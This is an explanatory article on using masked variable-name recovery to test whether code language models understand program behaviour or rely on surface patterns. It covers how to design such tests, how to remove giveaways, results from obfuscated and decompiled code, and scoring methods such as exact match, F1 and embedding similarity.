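# Recovering masked variable names as a test of whether code models understand programs

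## Names, behaviour and surface patterns in code

In a recovery test, an experimenter hides a variable's name wherever it occurs in a piece of code and asks a language model to supply the name from the code that remains. Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. Supplying a good name seems to require knowing what the variable does, so researchers have used these tests to study whether a model that handles code well has learned what programs do or relies on how code usually looks. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a model to check software for security holes.

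Here is a small case in the programming language Python:

```python
def f(xs):
    v = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > v: v = x
    return v
```

The function `f` takes a list, `xs`, and stores its first element in `v`. It then goes through the list, replacing the value of `v` with that of any larger element. At the end it returns `v`, which is 7 for the list 3, 7, 5.

Most programmers would call `v` `largest`, `max_so_far` or perhaps `best`, and nobody would call it `filename`, but the choice doesn't affect what the function returns. `v` is an identifier, a name that the programmer gives to a variable, function, field or class. Program semantics are what the program does when it runs, which the rules of the language determine regardless of what the local variables are called. Replacing `v` with `largest` at all four of its occurrences is a consistent renaming, also called "alpha-renaming",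 and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Consistent renaming means changing every occurrence of a variable and choosing a name that is not already in use. If someone renames `v` in the last line only, Python stops with an error, because no variable of that name exists. If someone renames `v` to `x` throughout, the program runs but returns the last element of the list, because two variables have become one. Any name that avoids such errors will work, including `smallest`. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, preserve a program's behaviour but discard its variable names. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) shows two loops in the language C, a `for` loop and a `while` loop that counts with a variable called `n`, which compile to the same instructions.

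Program semantics alone cannot determine the correct answer in a name-recovery test. That is slightly odd for a test of whether a model understands programs, and it is much of why the results are hard to interpret.

### Why guessing works at all

Programmers choose names to help other programmers read and change the code later. In *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014) define a coding convention as a restriction on how people write code that the language's grammar does not impose. They found that almost a quarter of the code reviews they examined contained suggestions about naming. In one example, from Microsoft in February 2014, a developer submitted a class with parameters called `res` and `str`. The class worked correctly, but a colleague objected that the names did not convey what the parameters meant, and the accepted version used `queryResults`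 and `queryStrings`.

Code therefore carries information through what Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, call two channels. The structure determines the program's behaviour, and the human-readable names convey what the programmer was trying to do. When they gave GPT-4o a program that plays Minesweeper, it summarised the program as a Minesweeper game. When they replaced only the names, it gave a line-by-line account of updates to a grid and didn't mention a game.

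Understanding the function is not always enough to recover the original name. If the author of `f` had been working with weather records, `v` might have been named `hottest`. Nothing in the five lines refers to weather, so a model that understood the function could still answer `largest`.

Names are guessable for a second reason, which is that people write much the same code over and over. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, tested this with a very simple kind of language model, the n-gram model, which predicts each token (a word or symbol) from the few before it. The prediction comes from counting. To find how likely token d is after a, b, c, one divides the number of times the sequence a b c d occurs in a collection of code by the number of times a b c occurs with anything after it:

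p(d | a b c) = count(a b c d) / count(a b c ∗)

After `for(i=0;i<10`, a programmer expects `;i++){`, and a statistical model can predict this too. Hindle and colleagues measured the quality of such predictions by cross-entropy, the average surprise per token in bits. For English, it fell to just under 8 bits, about the uncertainty of choosing among 256 equally likely tokens. For Java, it fell below 2 bits in some cases, equivalent to choosing among fewer than four.

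Part of that gap could come from Java's stricter grammar, so Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten Java projects. Each model predicted unseen parts of its own project better than it predicted the other nine. Grammar cannot explain this difference, because all ten projects share it. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) tested the question more directly and found that Java remained more repetitive than English after accounting for grammar and syntax, so some of the repetition comes from how people choose to write. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) developed the general idea into what it called the naturalness hypothesis, which holds that software is a form of human communication with statistical regularities like those of ordinary language, and that tools can exploit them.

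In *Recovering Clear, Natural Identifiers from Obfuscated JS Names*, Vasilescu, Casalnuovo and Devanbu (2017) argued that programmers tend to use the same name in the same context, so a hidden name can be recovered by finding the most likely name given the surrounding code. This is the name n that maximises p(n | context). The formula has no explicit term for what the program does.

Current models estimate that probability with neural networks and fill the gap in one of two ways. A masked language model learns to restore missing words from the text on both sides. *DOBF* (Roziere, Lachaux and colleagues, 2021) describes the original recipe for BERT, in which the trainers select 15 per cent of the tokens for the model to predict. They replace 80 per cent of the selected tokens with a mask symbol and 10 per cent with random words, and leave the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. A generative model,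 the kind behind today's chat assistants and coding agents, learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To run a recovery test on it, the experimenter puts the whole function into the prompt, with a placeholder where `v` stood, and asks for the name. Because the function comes before the answer, the model can still use the code on both sides of the gap. It can also write a name of any length, whereas a masked model fills a number of slots that the experimenter has fixed beforehand, which is awkward for a name like `max_so_far`.

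### What a correct guess may rest on

A model that answers `largest` for a masked variable name may have relied on surface statistics, which are regularities in which tokens occur near which others. Many programs contain code very like `if x > v: v = x`, often with `max` or `largest` in place of `v`. A model that has seen enough of them can fill the gap without relating the line to the rest of the function.

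An early system, JSNice, shows how far surface patterns can go. Raychev, Vechev and Krause presented it in *Predicting Program Properties from "Big Code"* (2015), where their worked example is a JavaScript function that cuts a string into chunks and stores the string's length in a variable called `r`. The system learned from existing code how well pairs of names go together in particular relations. For a variable that receives its value from a property called `length`, the name `length` scores 0.5 and `len` scores 0.4. For a variable on the right of `i <`, `len` scores 0.8 and `length` scores 0.6. The totals are 1.2 for `len` and 1.1 for `length`, so the system renames `r` to `len`. This is a good name, and the system found it by adding numbers from tables, without following any value through the program. Raychev and colleagues remark that the new names "tend to accurately capture what the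 program does". That is fair for `len` but hard to defend for the array that collects the chunks, which the system renamed `colNames` although the function has nothing to do with columns or names.

A guess may also rest on the variable's role, meaning the recurring job it does, such as counting steps, accumulating a total or keeping the best value so far. One line is not enough to show that `v` keeps the best value so far. The reader has to recognise that all four occurrences of `v` refer to the same variable, which is co-reference, and follow what happens to it. `v` starts as an element of the list, is compared with every other element, is replaced whenever the other element is larger, and ends as the result. The name `best` expresses this role, but the role alone does not show whether `largest` or `smallest` is correct. If the code used `<` instead of `>`, the variable would have the same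 role, but the name `largest` would be false.

The right name for `v` depends on the values it takes when the code runs. On the list 3, 7, 5, it starts at 3, is still 3 after the first pass through the loop, becomes 7 on the second and stays 7 on the third. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, define a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces, where a trace is the series of states the program passes through on one input. In every trace of this code, `v` equals the largest element met so far after each pass. A model that inferred the name `largest` from that fact would have used the program's semantics.

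These three routes to a name are not sharply separate. An experienced programmer who sees `if x > v: v = x` recognises the role of `v` at a glance, without stepping through a list to check it, and one would hardly say that she fails to understand the line. But she could step through it if asked, and she would notice if something elsewhere in the function broke the pattern. The answer `largest` alone does not show whether a model could do either, because all three routes lead to it.

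### Form, meaning and running code

A general argument about language models underlies this. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) distinguish form, the observable marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, the relation between those forms and something outside language. When people talk to each other, that something is what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only to predict strings receives only form, so it cannot learn meaning however much text it gets.

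In their best-known illustration, two English speakers stranded on separate islands write to each other through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages are about, but it learns to predict the replies well, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Its replies are good enough for small talk. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, or asks for help because a bear is chasing her, the octopus doesn't know what the words refer to and can only reply with the kind of thing that usually came next.

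Meaning is easier to define in Bender and Koller's second example, which uses Java code, than in their first, where critics can dispute whether an octopus, or a model, grasps the meaning of "coconut". They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a system that has learned what Java means knows how to execute it. They imagine training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program. They think this request is plainly unfair because the code alone does not include the information on how to run it.

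Experiments can address whether models understand code, because anyone can check a model's answer about what a program does by running it. Experimenters can also change what code means without changing how it looks, which is hardly possible with English. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives models a program and the formal rules of its language, then changes the meanings of familiar keywords to see whether the models' predictions follow the stated rules or patterns learned in training.

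Bender and Koller concede a gap in their Java argument. Real code on GitHub contains unit tests, short checks that a piece of code gives the expected result on a given input, and a learner could in principle get at the meaning of Java through them. They add that the developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret tests, which would give it partial access to meaning as well as form. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) examined how much a learner could gain from such access. They imagined one that may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. If every expression in a language keeps one value wherever it occurs, as `2+6` does in arithmetic, finitely many questions are enough to reproduce the language's meaning. If the value can depend on context, no such procedure works for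 some classes of languages. In their example, a constant M may be any natural number or infinity. However many comparisons of the form n < M have come out true, M might still be a finite number larger than every n tried.

Variables break the easy case because their values can change: `v` may be 3 at one point in a program and 7 at another. Still, the negative result concerns perfect reproduction across a class of languages built to be hard, and it leaves open how much a model can learn about ordinary Python.

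Jin and Rinard trained a model from scratch on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a grid, each preceded by five pairs of starting and final grids. The training text never showed the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of new specifications. Small classifiers trained on its internal activations could also predict the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle stood in front of it partway through a program, with fair but far from perfect accuracy. Jin and Rinard conclude that training a model to predict the next token does not prevent it from learning to represent what programs do. This seems right, but Bender and Koller could reply that input-output pairs are the partial access to meaning that they had allowed for. The programs also had no loops or variables, so nothing in them resembled `v`.

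Models trained on ordinary code and text, including those that Le and colleagues tested, now predict the output of many programs correctly, though less often once the names are removed. "Cannot execute code" therefore no longer describes these systems, whatever one thinks of the argument about pure form, and their training text was never pure form in Bender and Koller's sense. It is still unclear how much of a given success depends on what the code does and how much on how it looks. A recovery test addresses that question less directly than asking for an output, because an output follows from the program alone, while a name has to fit what the variable does and also be the word a programmer would choose for it. In Bender and Koller's terms, that choice belongs to communicative intent.

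### From a tool for readers to a test of models

Researchers first devised the task to build practical tools, not to test whether models understand programs. Allamanis and colleagues built Naturalize in 2014 to suggest conventional names to developers and code reviewers. JSNice followed in 2015. It restored readable names to minified JavaScript, the form websites send to the browser, in which names are cut to single letters to make files smaller and the code harder to copy. Vasilescu and colleagues built a system in 2017 that did the same by treating the job as translation. Security analysts also needed to recover names, because they often study malware for which they have only the machine code. A decompiler turns machine code back into something like source code, but prints placeholders such as `VAR1` where the names used to be. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha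 and Hwang, 2026) describes the hand-written rules that some decompilers used to choose better names. For instance, they named a variable passed to the text-copying function `strcpy` according to whether it was the source or the destination. Systems that learned to recover names in decompiled code appeared in 2018, followed by DIRE in 2019. In 2021 Roziere and colleagues made name recovery a training objective, used to prepare a model for learning other tasks. Researchers are still building such tools, and *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) counts 30 studies that trained models to recover names and other symbols.

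It does not matter to a person reading minified code how the system found `len`, so the early papers could use the word "understand" loosely, and they did. In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, which shares its title with the Naturalize paper, Allamanis (2016) describes models trained to understand the role and function of each variable, but in the lay summary he puts the same word in quotation marks. *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (2017) used variable naming as one of two tasks to show the advantage of giving a model more of a program's semantic structure. It made the stronger claim, that the task "requires to learn (some) semantics of programs", only about the other task, choosing which existing variable belongs in a given place.

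By 2021 the claim was being made about naming itself. Roziere and colleagues write that finding informative names requires a model to learn "a deep understanding of code semantics". They give the example of a hidden variable that holds a collection of items. When the code removes items with `.pop(0)`, which takes the oldest, their model names the variable `queue`, and when the code uses `.pop()`, which takes the newest, the model names it `stack`. Both names are right, and they reflect a real difference in behaviour. But the two calls differ only by the `0` in the brackets, and code that contains `.pop(0)` probably contains the word `queue` more often than other code does. A model that had learned only that association would give the same two answers.

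## Choosing what to mask and removing giveaways

Roziere and colleagues got the answers `queue` and `stack` after hiding the variable's name everywhere in the function. If they had hidden it in only one place, the model could have copied it from another. In their example, a breadth-first search, one line creates a list called `queue` and the next line loops while `queue` still has items. If only the first `queue` is hidden, the second refers to an undefined variable, so the missing name must be `queue`.

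### One occurrence or all of them

Suppose the last line of `f` reads `return ___` and the rest is intact. The possible answers, `v`, `x` and `xs`, all appear in the visible code. Choosing `v` requires some grasp of co-reference, but not knowledge of what the variable should be called. If the programmer had named it `banana`, a good model would correctly answer `banana`.

To test naming, the experimenter replaces all four occurrences of the variable with the same placeholder, so that a reader can tell that the value compared in the loop is also the value returned at the end. (Using a different placeholder for each occurrence hides that they refer to the same variable, which makes a useful control.) If the experimenter hides several variables at once, each variable needs its own placeholder. Banerjee, Pal and colleagues (2020), in *Variable Name Recovery in Decompiled Binary Code using Constrained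 Masked Language Modeling*, trained a BERT-style model to name variables in decompiled C, but their task definition replaces every variable with the same symbol. In `f` this would turn the fourth line into `if ___ > ___: ___ = ___`, and a reader couldn't tell which gaps stand for the same variable. Numbered placeholders such as `VAR_0` and `VAR_1`, which Roziere and colleagues use, avoid the problem.

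Banerjee and colleagues also found that training a model to fill random gaps does not teach it to name variables. A model with only that training recovered at most 5.5 per cent of the names when it had to supply every occurrence. After further training with all variable names masked, it recovered 87.0 per cent. Some of the difference is probably just the model's initial unfamiliarity with the format.

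When replacing a name, *Neural Variable Name Repair* (2025) uses a search pattern that matches only standalone occurrences. Otherwise, hiding `x` in `f` would also turn `xs` into a placeholder followed by `s`. A text search still cannot distinguish a variable from an unrelated field with the same spelling, so it is safer to use a tool that parses the code and identifies which declaration each name refers to.

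### Choosing a variable instead of naming one

Masking a single occurrence of a variable is a flaw in a naming test, but it works well for a different task, "variable misuse", which *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* introduced. The experimenter blanks out one use of a variable, and the model chooses among all the variables that the compiler would accept at that point. In the paper's C# code, the correct variable had an average of 3.8 acceptable alternatives. The model, a neural network that works on a graph of the program, chose correctly 85.5 per cent of the time in projects it had partly seen in training and 78.2 per cent in new ones. A baseline that was given only the surrounding tokens and each candidate's name and type scored 50.0 per cent on the partly seen projects.

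In `f`, both `return v` and `return x` run without error, but on the list 3, 7, 5 the first returns 7 and the second returns 5. To choose between them, a model has to work out which value the function is meant to produce, but it doesn't need words to describe that value. When the experimenters removed the text labels from the graph, leaving the types and the links that trace data through the program, accuracy on variable misuse fell only from 85.5 to 84.3 per cent, while accuracy on naming fell from 53.6 to 31.8 per cent. Variable misuse therefore seems the better measure of whether a model can follow values through a program, and naming depends much more on the words nearby.

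But it has its own shortcuts. In one example, the network correctly passed `httpMethod` and `absoluteUrl` to a function because the function's parameters had matching names. In another, two variables pointed to the same object, so the program would have behaved the same with either, but only one counted as correct.

The task is also directly useful for finding bugs. In the database RavenDB, the network flagged a test that checked `clazz` twice when the second check should have been on `first`. The code still compiled. The researchers reviewed a sample of the places where the network most confidently predicted a different variable from the one the programmer had used, and found three real bugs in RavenDB and three in Microsoft's C# compiler.

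### Evidence about the variable and leaks of the answer

Even with every occurrence of `v` hidden, the rest of the code may still reveal its name. A useful test for each clue is whether it would remain if a different programmer wrote the same program with their own choice of names. Operators, constants and calls to standard libraries would remain because the program's behaviour depends on them, so they are legitimate evidence. The function's name, the comments and the other variables' names might all change.

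The function's own name often gives away the most. If `f` had been called `find_largest`, a model could name `v` without reading the body. The experimenter should replace the function's name with a placeholder in the definition and wherever other code calls it. They can also delete comments, including the descriptions that Python programmers write at the top of a function.

Text inside quotation marks is harder to deal with because it is part of what the program does. For example, `print("largest so far:", v)` contains the answer. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such text helps, using 100 Java methods in which a tool had replaced the programmers' names. When the tool also encrypted the quoted text, the average similarity between recovered and original names changed by less than half a point out of 100 for both models tested. The sample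 is small, and an average can hide the few cases where the text reveals the answer. It takes very little work to search each test item for the answer and its parts and discard the items that contain them.

#### Other variables' names

Models recover masked names much better when they can see related names. One of Roziere and colleagues' models recovered 61.1 per cent of names when a single identifier was missing and 41.8 per cent when all of them were. Naming accuracy also fell in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, to 31.2 per cent, when the graph lacked certain links, including those from a variable to the expression that produced its value and to the name of the parameter that received it. The same change lowered accuracy on variable misuse by only about five points.

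A person reading unfamiliar code uses these names too, so it would be odd to call them cheating. But they are evidence about the programmer's vocabulary and subject more than about what the variable does. If `xs` were called `temperatures`, a model might well answer `hottest`, which would be a good answer, and `temperatures` would have supplied half of it. The sensible course is to run the test both ways and report both scores. With everything hidden, `f` becomes:

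```python
def FUNC_0(VAR_0):
    VAR_1 = VAR_0[0]
    for VAR_2 in VAR_0:
        if VAR_2 > VAR_1: VAR_1 = VAR_2
    return VAR_1
```

Scores for recovering every name and for recovering a single name are comparable only if the model has been trained equally on both formats. Roziere and colleagues trained a model solely on code with every identifier hidden. It recovered 45.6 per cent of names in such code, but only 18.1 per cent when one name was hidden and the rest were visible. It presumably did worse despite the extra information because it had not been trained on that format.

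#### Types and library calls

A built-in type such as `int` describes the values a variable can hold, so it is fair evidence for the variable's name. But programmers often name variables after types they defined themselves. Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, show a C function with a variable `clos` of type `grecs_format_closure` and a parameter `val` of type `grecs_value`. A reader could guess both names from the types alone. Pal and colleagues wanted their training data to resemble the programs security analysts see, which lack type information, so they replaced each type with a generic one of suitable size. For example, `grecs_value *val` became `__int64 val`. In source code, it is enough to replace each programmer-defined type with its own placeholder, so that a reader can still see which variables share a type.

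Library calls should stay unmasked. Nobody could tell what a function does without calls such as `append` or `strcpy`, and the programmer didn't choose their names. A model could still guess a variable name by association, such as `queue` from `.pop(0)`, but removing the calls to prevent this would also remove the behaviour the model is supposed to understand.

#### Names supplied by a decompiler

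Decompiled code no longer has the programmer's variable names, but the names the decompiler puts in their place may contain hints. The decompiler Ghidra puts the type into a prefix, so `iVar1` is an integer and `pcVar2` points to a character. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) gives an example from code that sends a malicious network packet. IDA Pro, another decompiler, names one variable `v29`, which means nothing, and another `n`, based on the variable's type and the library functions that use it. The programmer had called the second variable `ip_hdrlen`, for the length of a header in the packet. The name `n` is much less specific, but it still hints at a length or a count.

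The hint rests on legitimate evidence, since the model can also see the type and the library calls. But the decompiler has already done part of the inference, so the model's score would partly reflect the decompiler's work. The help is also uneven. Abusabha and Hwang note that naming rules of this kind work poorly outside the cases they were written for. Neutral numbered placeholders remove both problems.

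#### The number of gaps

Giving a masked model one mask token for each token in the original name reveals how many tokens the name has. If `largest` is one token and `max_so_far` is four, a single mask token lets the model rule out `max_so_far` without using the surrounding code.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much it helps to tell the model the number of tokens in a masked name. Their larger model recovered 92.6 per cent of names with the true number and 87.0 per cent without it. To guess names without the number, their program tried one gap, then two, up to a limit, and kept the name whose tokens had the highest average probability. This method favours shorter names, which tend to get higher averages.

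Pal and colleagues later avoided the issue by adding about 50,000 common variable names to the model's vocabulary as single tokens, so that every name fills exactly one masked token, but the model cannot produce a name outside that list. A generative model needs neither workaround. The problem has returned with diffusion language models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several rounds. *DreamOn* (2026) reports that one such model, DreamCoder-7B, gets much worse at filling gaps in code when the row is not the true length. Its method lets the model add and delete masks as it goes, which brings performance close to that achieved with the true length. *Diffusion LMs Can Approximate Optimal Infilling Lengths Implicitly* (2026) found that a model's confidence peaks near the true length, so a program can search for the peak without having the length in advance.

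### Finding the names and seeing enough code

So far, the model has been told which names to supply. An analyst with a real program may not know which names need recovering, because obfuscators, the tools that make code harder to read, replace some names and leave others alone. Decompilers also create variables that were not in the original source. Pal and colleagues train their model to flag these separately. A recovery test should leave them out because they have no original names to recover.

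Queyrut and colleagues treated detecting replaced names and recovering the originals as separate tasks. They took 51 recent Java projects, compiled them, ran each through the obfuscators ProGuard, yGuard and Allatori, and turned the results back into source code. This gave them 175,864 methods (functions that belong to a class). They tested three models with openly available weights: Qwen3-30B with its reasoning mode switched off, OLMo 3.1-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the recovery task, the models received the correct list of names to replace, each labelled as a class, method or field (a variable stored in an object).

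They removed giveaways thoroughly. They deleted comments, took all surrounding code from the obfuscated version, and left out configuration files, where original names can survive. Library names stayed readable. They tested each model under six conditions, which differed in how much code it saw besides the method itself. The figures are the percentages of names each model recovered exactly, averaged over methods.

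| Code shown besides the method | Qwen | OLMo | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 4.63 | 9.86 |
| Outline of its class | 7.49 | 6.32 | 13.50 |
| Whole class | 8.35 | 6.47 | 15.77 |
| Whole class, plus methods that call it or that it calls | 8.42 | 6.46 | 16.42 |
| Passages retrieved automatically from the project | 5.79 | 5.48 | 14.31 |
| One or two short look-ups chosen by the model | 5.90 | 5.31 | 12.09 |

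The peak of 16.42 per cent is low, but exact matching is strict and gives no credit for `logger` when the original was `log`. DeepSeek gained the most from seeing more code. Adding callers and callees may help more than the small gain suggests, since 38 per cent of methods had none to add. DeepSeek's lead is harder to interpret because some of the projects may predate its training, while all are newer than the other two models.

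The results for detecting replaced names were quite different. Detection was scored by F1, which combines the share of flagged names that had been replaced with the share of replaced names that the model flagged. Every model did best with the short look-ups, and DeepSeek reached 91.56 per cent with them on code obfuscated with yGuard. Extra code that the model had not chosen could lower the score. DeepSeek scored between 80.69 and 85.75 per cent on the method alone, depending on the obfuscator, and lost 16 to 20 points when it saw the whole class. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that irrelevant code interferes with detection, but they did not establish the cause.

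A high detection score probably has little to do with understanding the program. All three obfuscators produced short, meaningless names, mostly of one or two characters, so a model can detect many of them by noticing which names look odd. The obfuscators also renamed only names that the project itself defines, which a model may be able to identify with a look-up. Consistent with this, whether a model had detected a name was almost uncorrelated with how well it later recovered that name. Detection still matters in practice, because Qwen and OLMo lost about half their exact matches when they had to work from their own detections instead of the correct list.

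None of these figures applies directly to a variable like `v`, because Queyrut and colleagues tested the names of classes, methods and fields but not local variables. A class name often stands for an idea whose definition is in another file, whereas all the code that uses `v` is within five lines. Fields are the closest to local variables in this respect, and they were the easiest to recover exactly, at 32.93 per cent for DeepSeek with retrieved passages. Pal and colleagues did study variables inside functions and report about 54 per cent exact recovery in decompiled C and C++, but with a model they had trained for the purpose.

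Comparing scores across studies is risky. When Queyrut and colleagues ran the model that Roziere and colleagues released, it recovered 1.07 per cent of names exactly. A model of the same family had recovered 45.6 per cent in the original tests. The later test used newer code that had been through a decompiler, covered different kinds of names and averaged the scores differently. Any of these differences could account for much of the drop.

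### A set-up to follow

For a test of whether a model can work out what a local variable does, these choices seem the most defensible:

1. Choose a variable that a programmer named, and use a parser to replace every occurrence of it with one numbered placeholder.
2. Delete comments. Put placeholders in for the function's name and for any types the programmer defined. Keep operators, constants, built-in types and library calls.
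3. Search what is left, including quoted text, for the original name and its parts, and discard the item if they turn up.
4. Run each item twice, once with the other variables' names in place and once with a separate placeholder for each, and report both scores.
5. Tell the model which placeholder to name, and let it write a name of any length. If the model needs a fixed number of gaps, try several numbers and never supply the true one.
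6. Start with the function alone. Add the surrounding class or file as a separate condition, and apply the same replacements to the added code.

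## Scoring a recovered name

Suppose the programmer who wrote `f` had called its variable `max_value` instead of `v`. Given the masked function, four models predict `largest`, `maxVal`, `min_value` and `result`. The first two are good names. `result` is vague but accurate, because the function returns the variable. `min_value` is wrong. A useful score would rank `min_value` last, but most commonly used scores do not.

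### Exact match and agreement among programmers

Exact match scores a guess 1 if it is identical to the original name and 0 otherwise. All four guesses get 0. It needs no judge and anyone can reproduce it, but it scores `largest` and `min_value` as equally wrong.

*Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) applies exact match to all of a program's variables at once. It drops very common names such as `i`, `tmp` and `len`, then divides the number of names that the original and recovered code share by the number in the original. In its example, the original names are `count`, `buffer` and `total`, and the recovered names are `count`, `buf` and `total`. The score is 2/3 because `buf` does not match `buffer`. An added weakness of comparing sets of names is that the score ignores which variable received which name, so a model that swapped `count` and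 `total` would still score 2/3.

A low exact-match score is hard to interpret without knowing how often a competent programmer would hit on the original name. Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021), in *How Developers Choose Names*, put this to 234 students and professional developers. They described programming scenarios, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and asked for names for the variables, constants and functions that a program would need. People tend to reuse words from a description, so many participants read it in Hebrew and chose names in English. If a share pᵢ of the participants chose name i, the chance that two of them would choose the same name is

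P(same name) = Σ pᵢ²

If four people out of ten chose `largest`, three chose `max_value` and the other three each chose something different, the sum of the squared shares would be 0.16 + 0.09 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.28, or 28 per cent. Across 47 cases the median was only 6.9 per cent. The highest figure was 64.6 per cent, for the data structure that describes the maze, which 28 of 35 people called `maze`.

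Even 6.9 per cent is slightly too high, because the formula counts each answer as a match with itself. Removing these self-matches from the published results lowers the median to about 5 per cent. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) used the uncorrected formula in a similar experiment and found a median of 4.9 per cent.

These participants were naming variables in programs that had not been written. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) used real code, which made it close to a recovery test on people. In one experiment, 45 participants saw three short Python functions from GitHub, each renamed `foo`, with single letters in place of the variable names. In another, 71 participants named the variables in a longer program that scores a quiz, with the help of a description in Hebrew and very descriptive function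 names. The median chance of agreement over both experiments was 6.0 per cent.

A model can do better than this by always giving the most popular name. Its chance of a match is that name's share of the answers, which is 0.4 in the example with ten people. No other guess is more likely to match, so this share is a ceiling on exact match if the original programmer chose names as these participants did. In Alpern and colleagues' results, the share averages about 14 per cent across the variables in the GitHub functions and 29 per cent across those in the quiz program.

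For variables like these, one should therefore expect an exact-match score of at most about 15 to 30 per cent on unseen code. This estimate is rough because it rests on 35 variables. It also excludes loop counters, which are common in real code and easy to name, so the ceiling for an ordinary mix of variables would be higher. Still, a score far above this range, such as the 54 per cent that Pal and colleagues report for decompiled code, probably depends partly on information other than what each variable does, perhaps a project's naming habits or memory of the same code. By the same standard, the peak of 16.42 per cent that Queyrut and colleagues found looks less poor than it did, although they tested other kinds of names.

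Programmers can understand code in the same way and still choose different names. One constant in the quiz program holds the number of points for a correct answer. Of the names people gave it, 95 per cent contained "score", "points" or an abbreviation, yet the most popular full name made up only 11 per cent. Some people attached the points to the question and others to the answer, and many didn't mention that the answer had to be correct. Feitelson and colleagues found much more agreement when people read names than when they chose them. For example, 98 of 100 participants agreed that a function called `arrangeFilesByName` sorts a list of files.

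### Overlap between the words in a name

A more lenient score splits each name into words, at underscores and capital letters, and compares the words. Precision is the share of the guess's words that appear in the original name, and recall is the share of the original's words that appear in the guess. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Against `max_value`, the four guesses get these scores:

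| Guess | Words | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `largest` | largest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `maxVal` | max, val | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `min_value` | min, value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `result` | result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false name now ties for first place, and `largest` ties for last with `result`. Counting the letters that differ doesn't help, because turning `max_val` into `max_value` takes two single-letter edits, and so does turning `min_value` into `max_value`. *VarCLR* (Chen, Lacomis and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example: `minimum` is two edits from both `minimal` and `maximum`.

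One repair is to count two words as a match if they have similar meanings. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names* to score GenNm, their system for naming variables in decompiled code. They match words using spelling rules and clusters of words learned from code. If `val` matches `value`, the score for `maxVal` rises to 1. If `largest` matches `max`, its precision is 1 and its recall 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. The scores then depend on the clusters, and if these also group `min` with `max`, `min_value` scores 1 too.

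Some good guesses share no words with the original name, as with `wait_sec` and `timeout`, an example from Xu and colleagues. F1 also ignores word order, so it can score a wrong guess too high. `idx_to_word` and `word_to_idx`, a pair that Chen and colleagues mention, contain the same words and so have an F1 of 1, but one converts positions to words and the other does the reverse.

### Embedding similarity

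An embedding represents a name as a vector, a list of numbers that a model has learned from how people use the name. The usual way to compare two names is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two names' vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It can correctly score `largest` as close to `max`, because programmers use the two names in similar code. But it can also score `min` as close to `max`, because the code that uses them often differs only in the direction of a comparison.

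A toy calculation shows how badly this can go. One simple method represents a name by the average of its words' vectors. Suppose that each word's vector has length 1, that `max` and `min` have a cosine of 0.8, and that `value` is at right angles to both. Suppose also that `largest` is a perfect synonym of `max`, with an identical vector. Then

cos(`max_value`, `min_value`) = (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9

cos(`max_value`, `largest`) = 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71

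The false name scores higher than the perfect synonym because it shares the word `value` and because `min` is close to `max`. These numbers are invented, but *IdBench* (Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel, 2019) found the same problem in real embeddings. It asked 500 developers to rate how related pairs of names are and whether one name could replace the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, `rows` and `columns` scored 0.88 for relatedness but 0.08 for similarity, meaning that almost nobody would swap them.

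Wainakh and colleagues then compared the developers' ratings with five kinds of embedding. The best one matched the ratings of relatedness fairly well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.74, but reached only 0.38 for similarity. Counting spelling edits reached 0.32. For the name `minText`, two embeddings gave `maxText` as the closest available name.

Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by training on examples of interchangeable names. They collected 66,855 cases in which a developer renamed a variable in a small change to a C# project, and trained a model to move each old name towards its replacement and away from other names. On the subset of Wainakh and colleagues' data where the raters agreed most, the model's correlation with the similarity ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier embedding. But `maxText` was still the third closest name to `minText`, ahead of `min`.

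Both studies are several years old, and newer embedding models may separate opposites better. An easy check before using a model is to compare its scores for pairs such as `max_value` and `min_value` with its scores for synonyms. The cut-off for a "good" score also needs checking because, as Wainakh and colleagues point out, a cosine similarity of 0.3 may be high in one embedding and low in another.

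### Ratings by people and models

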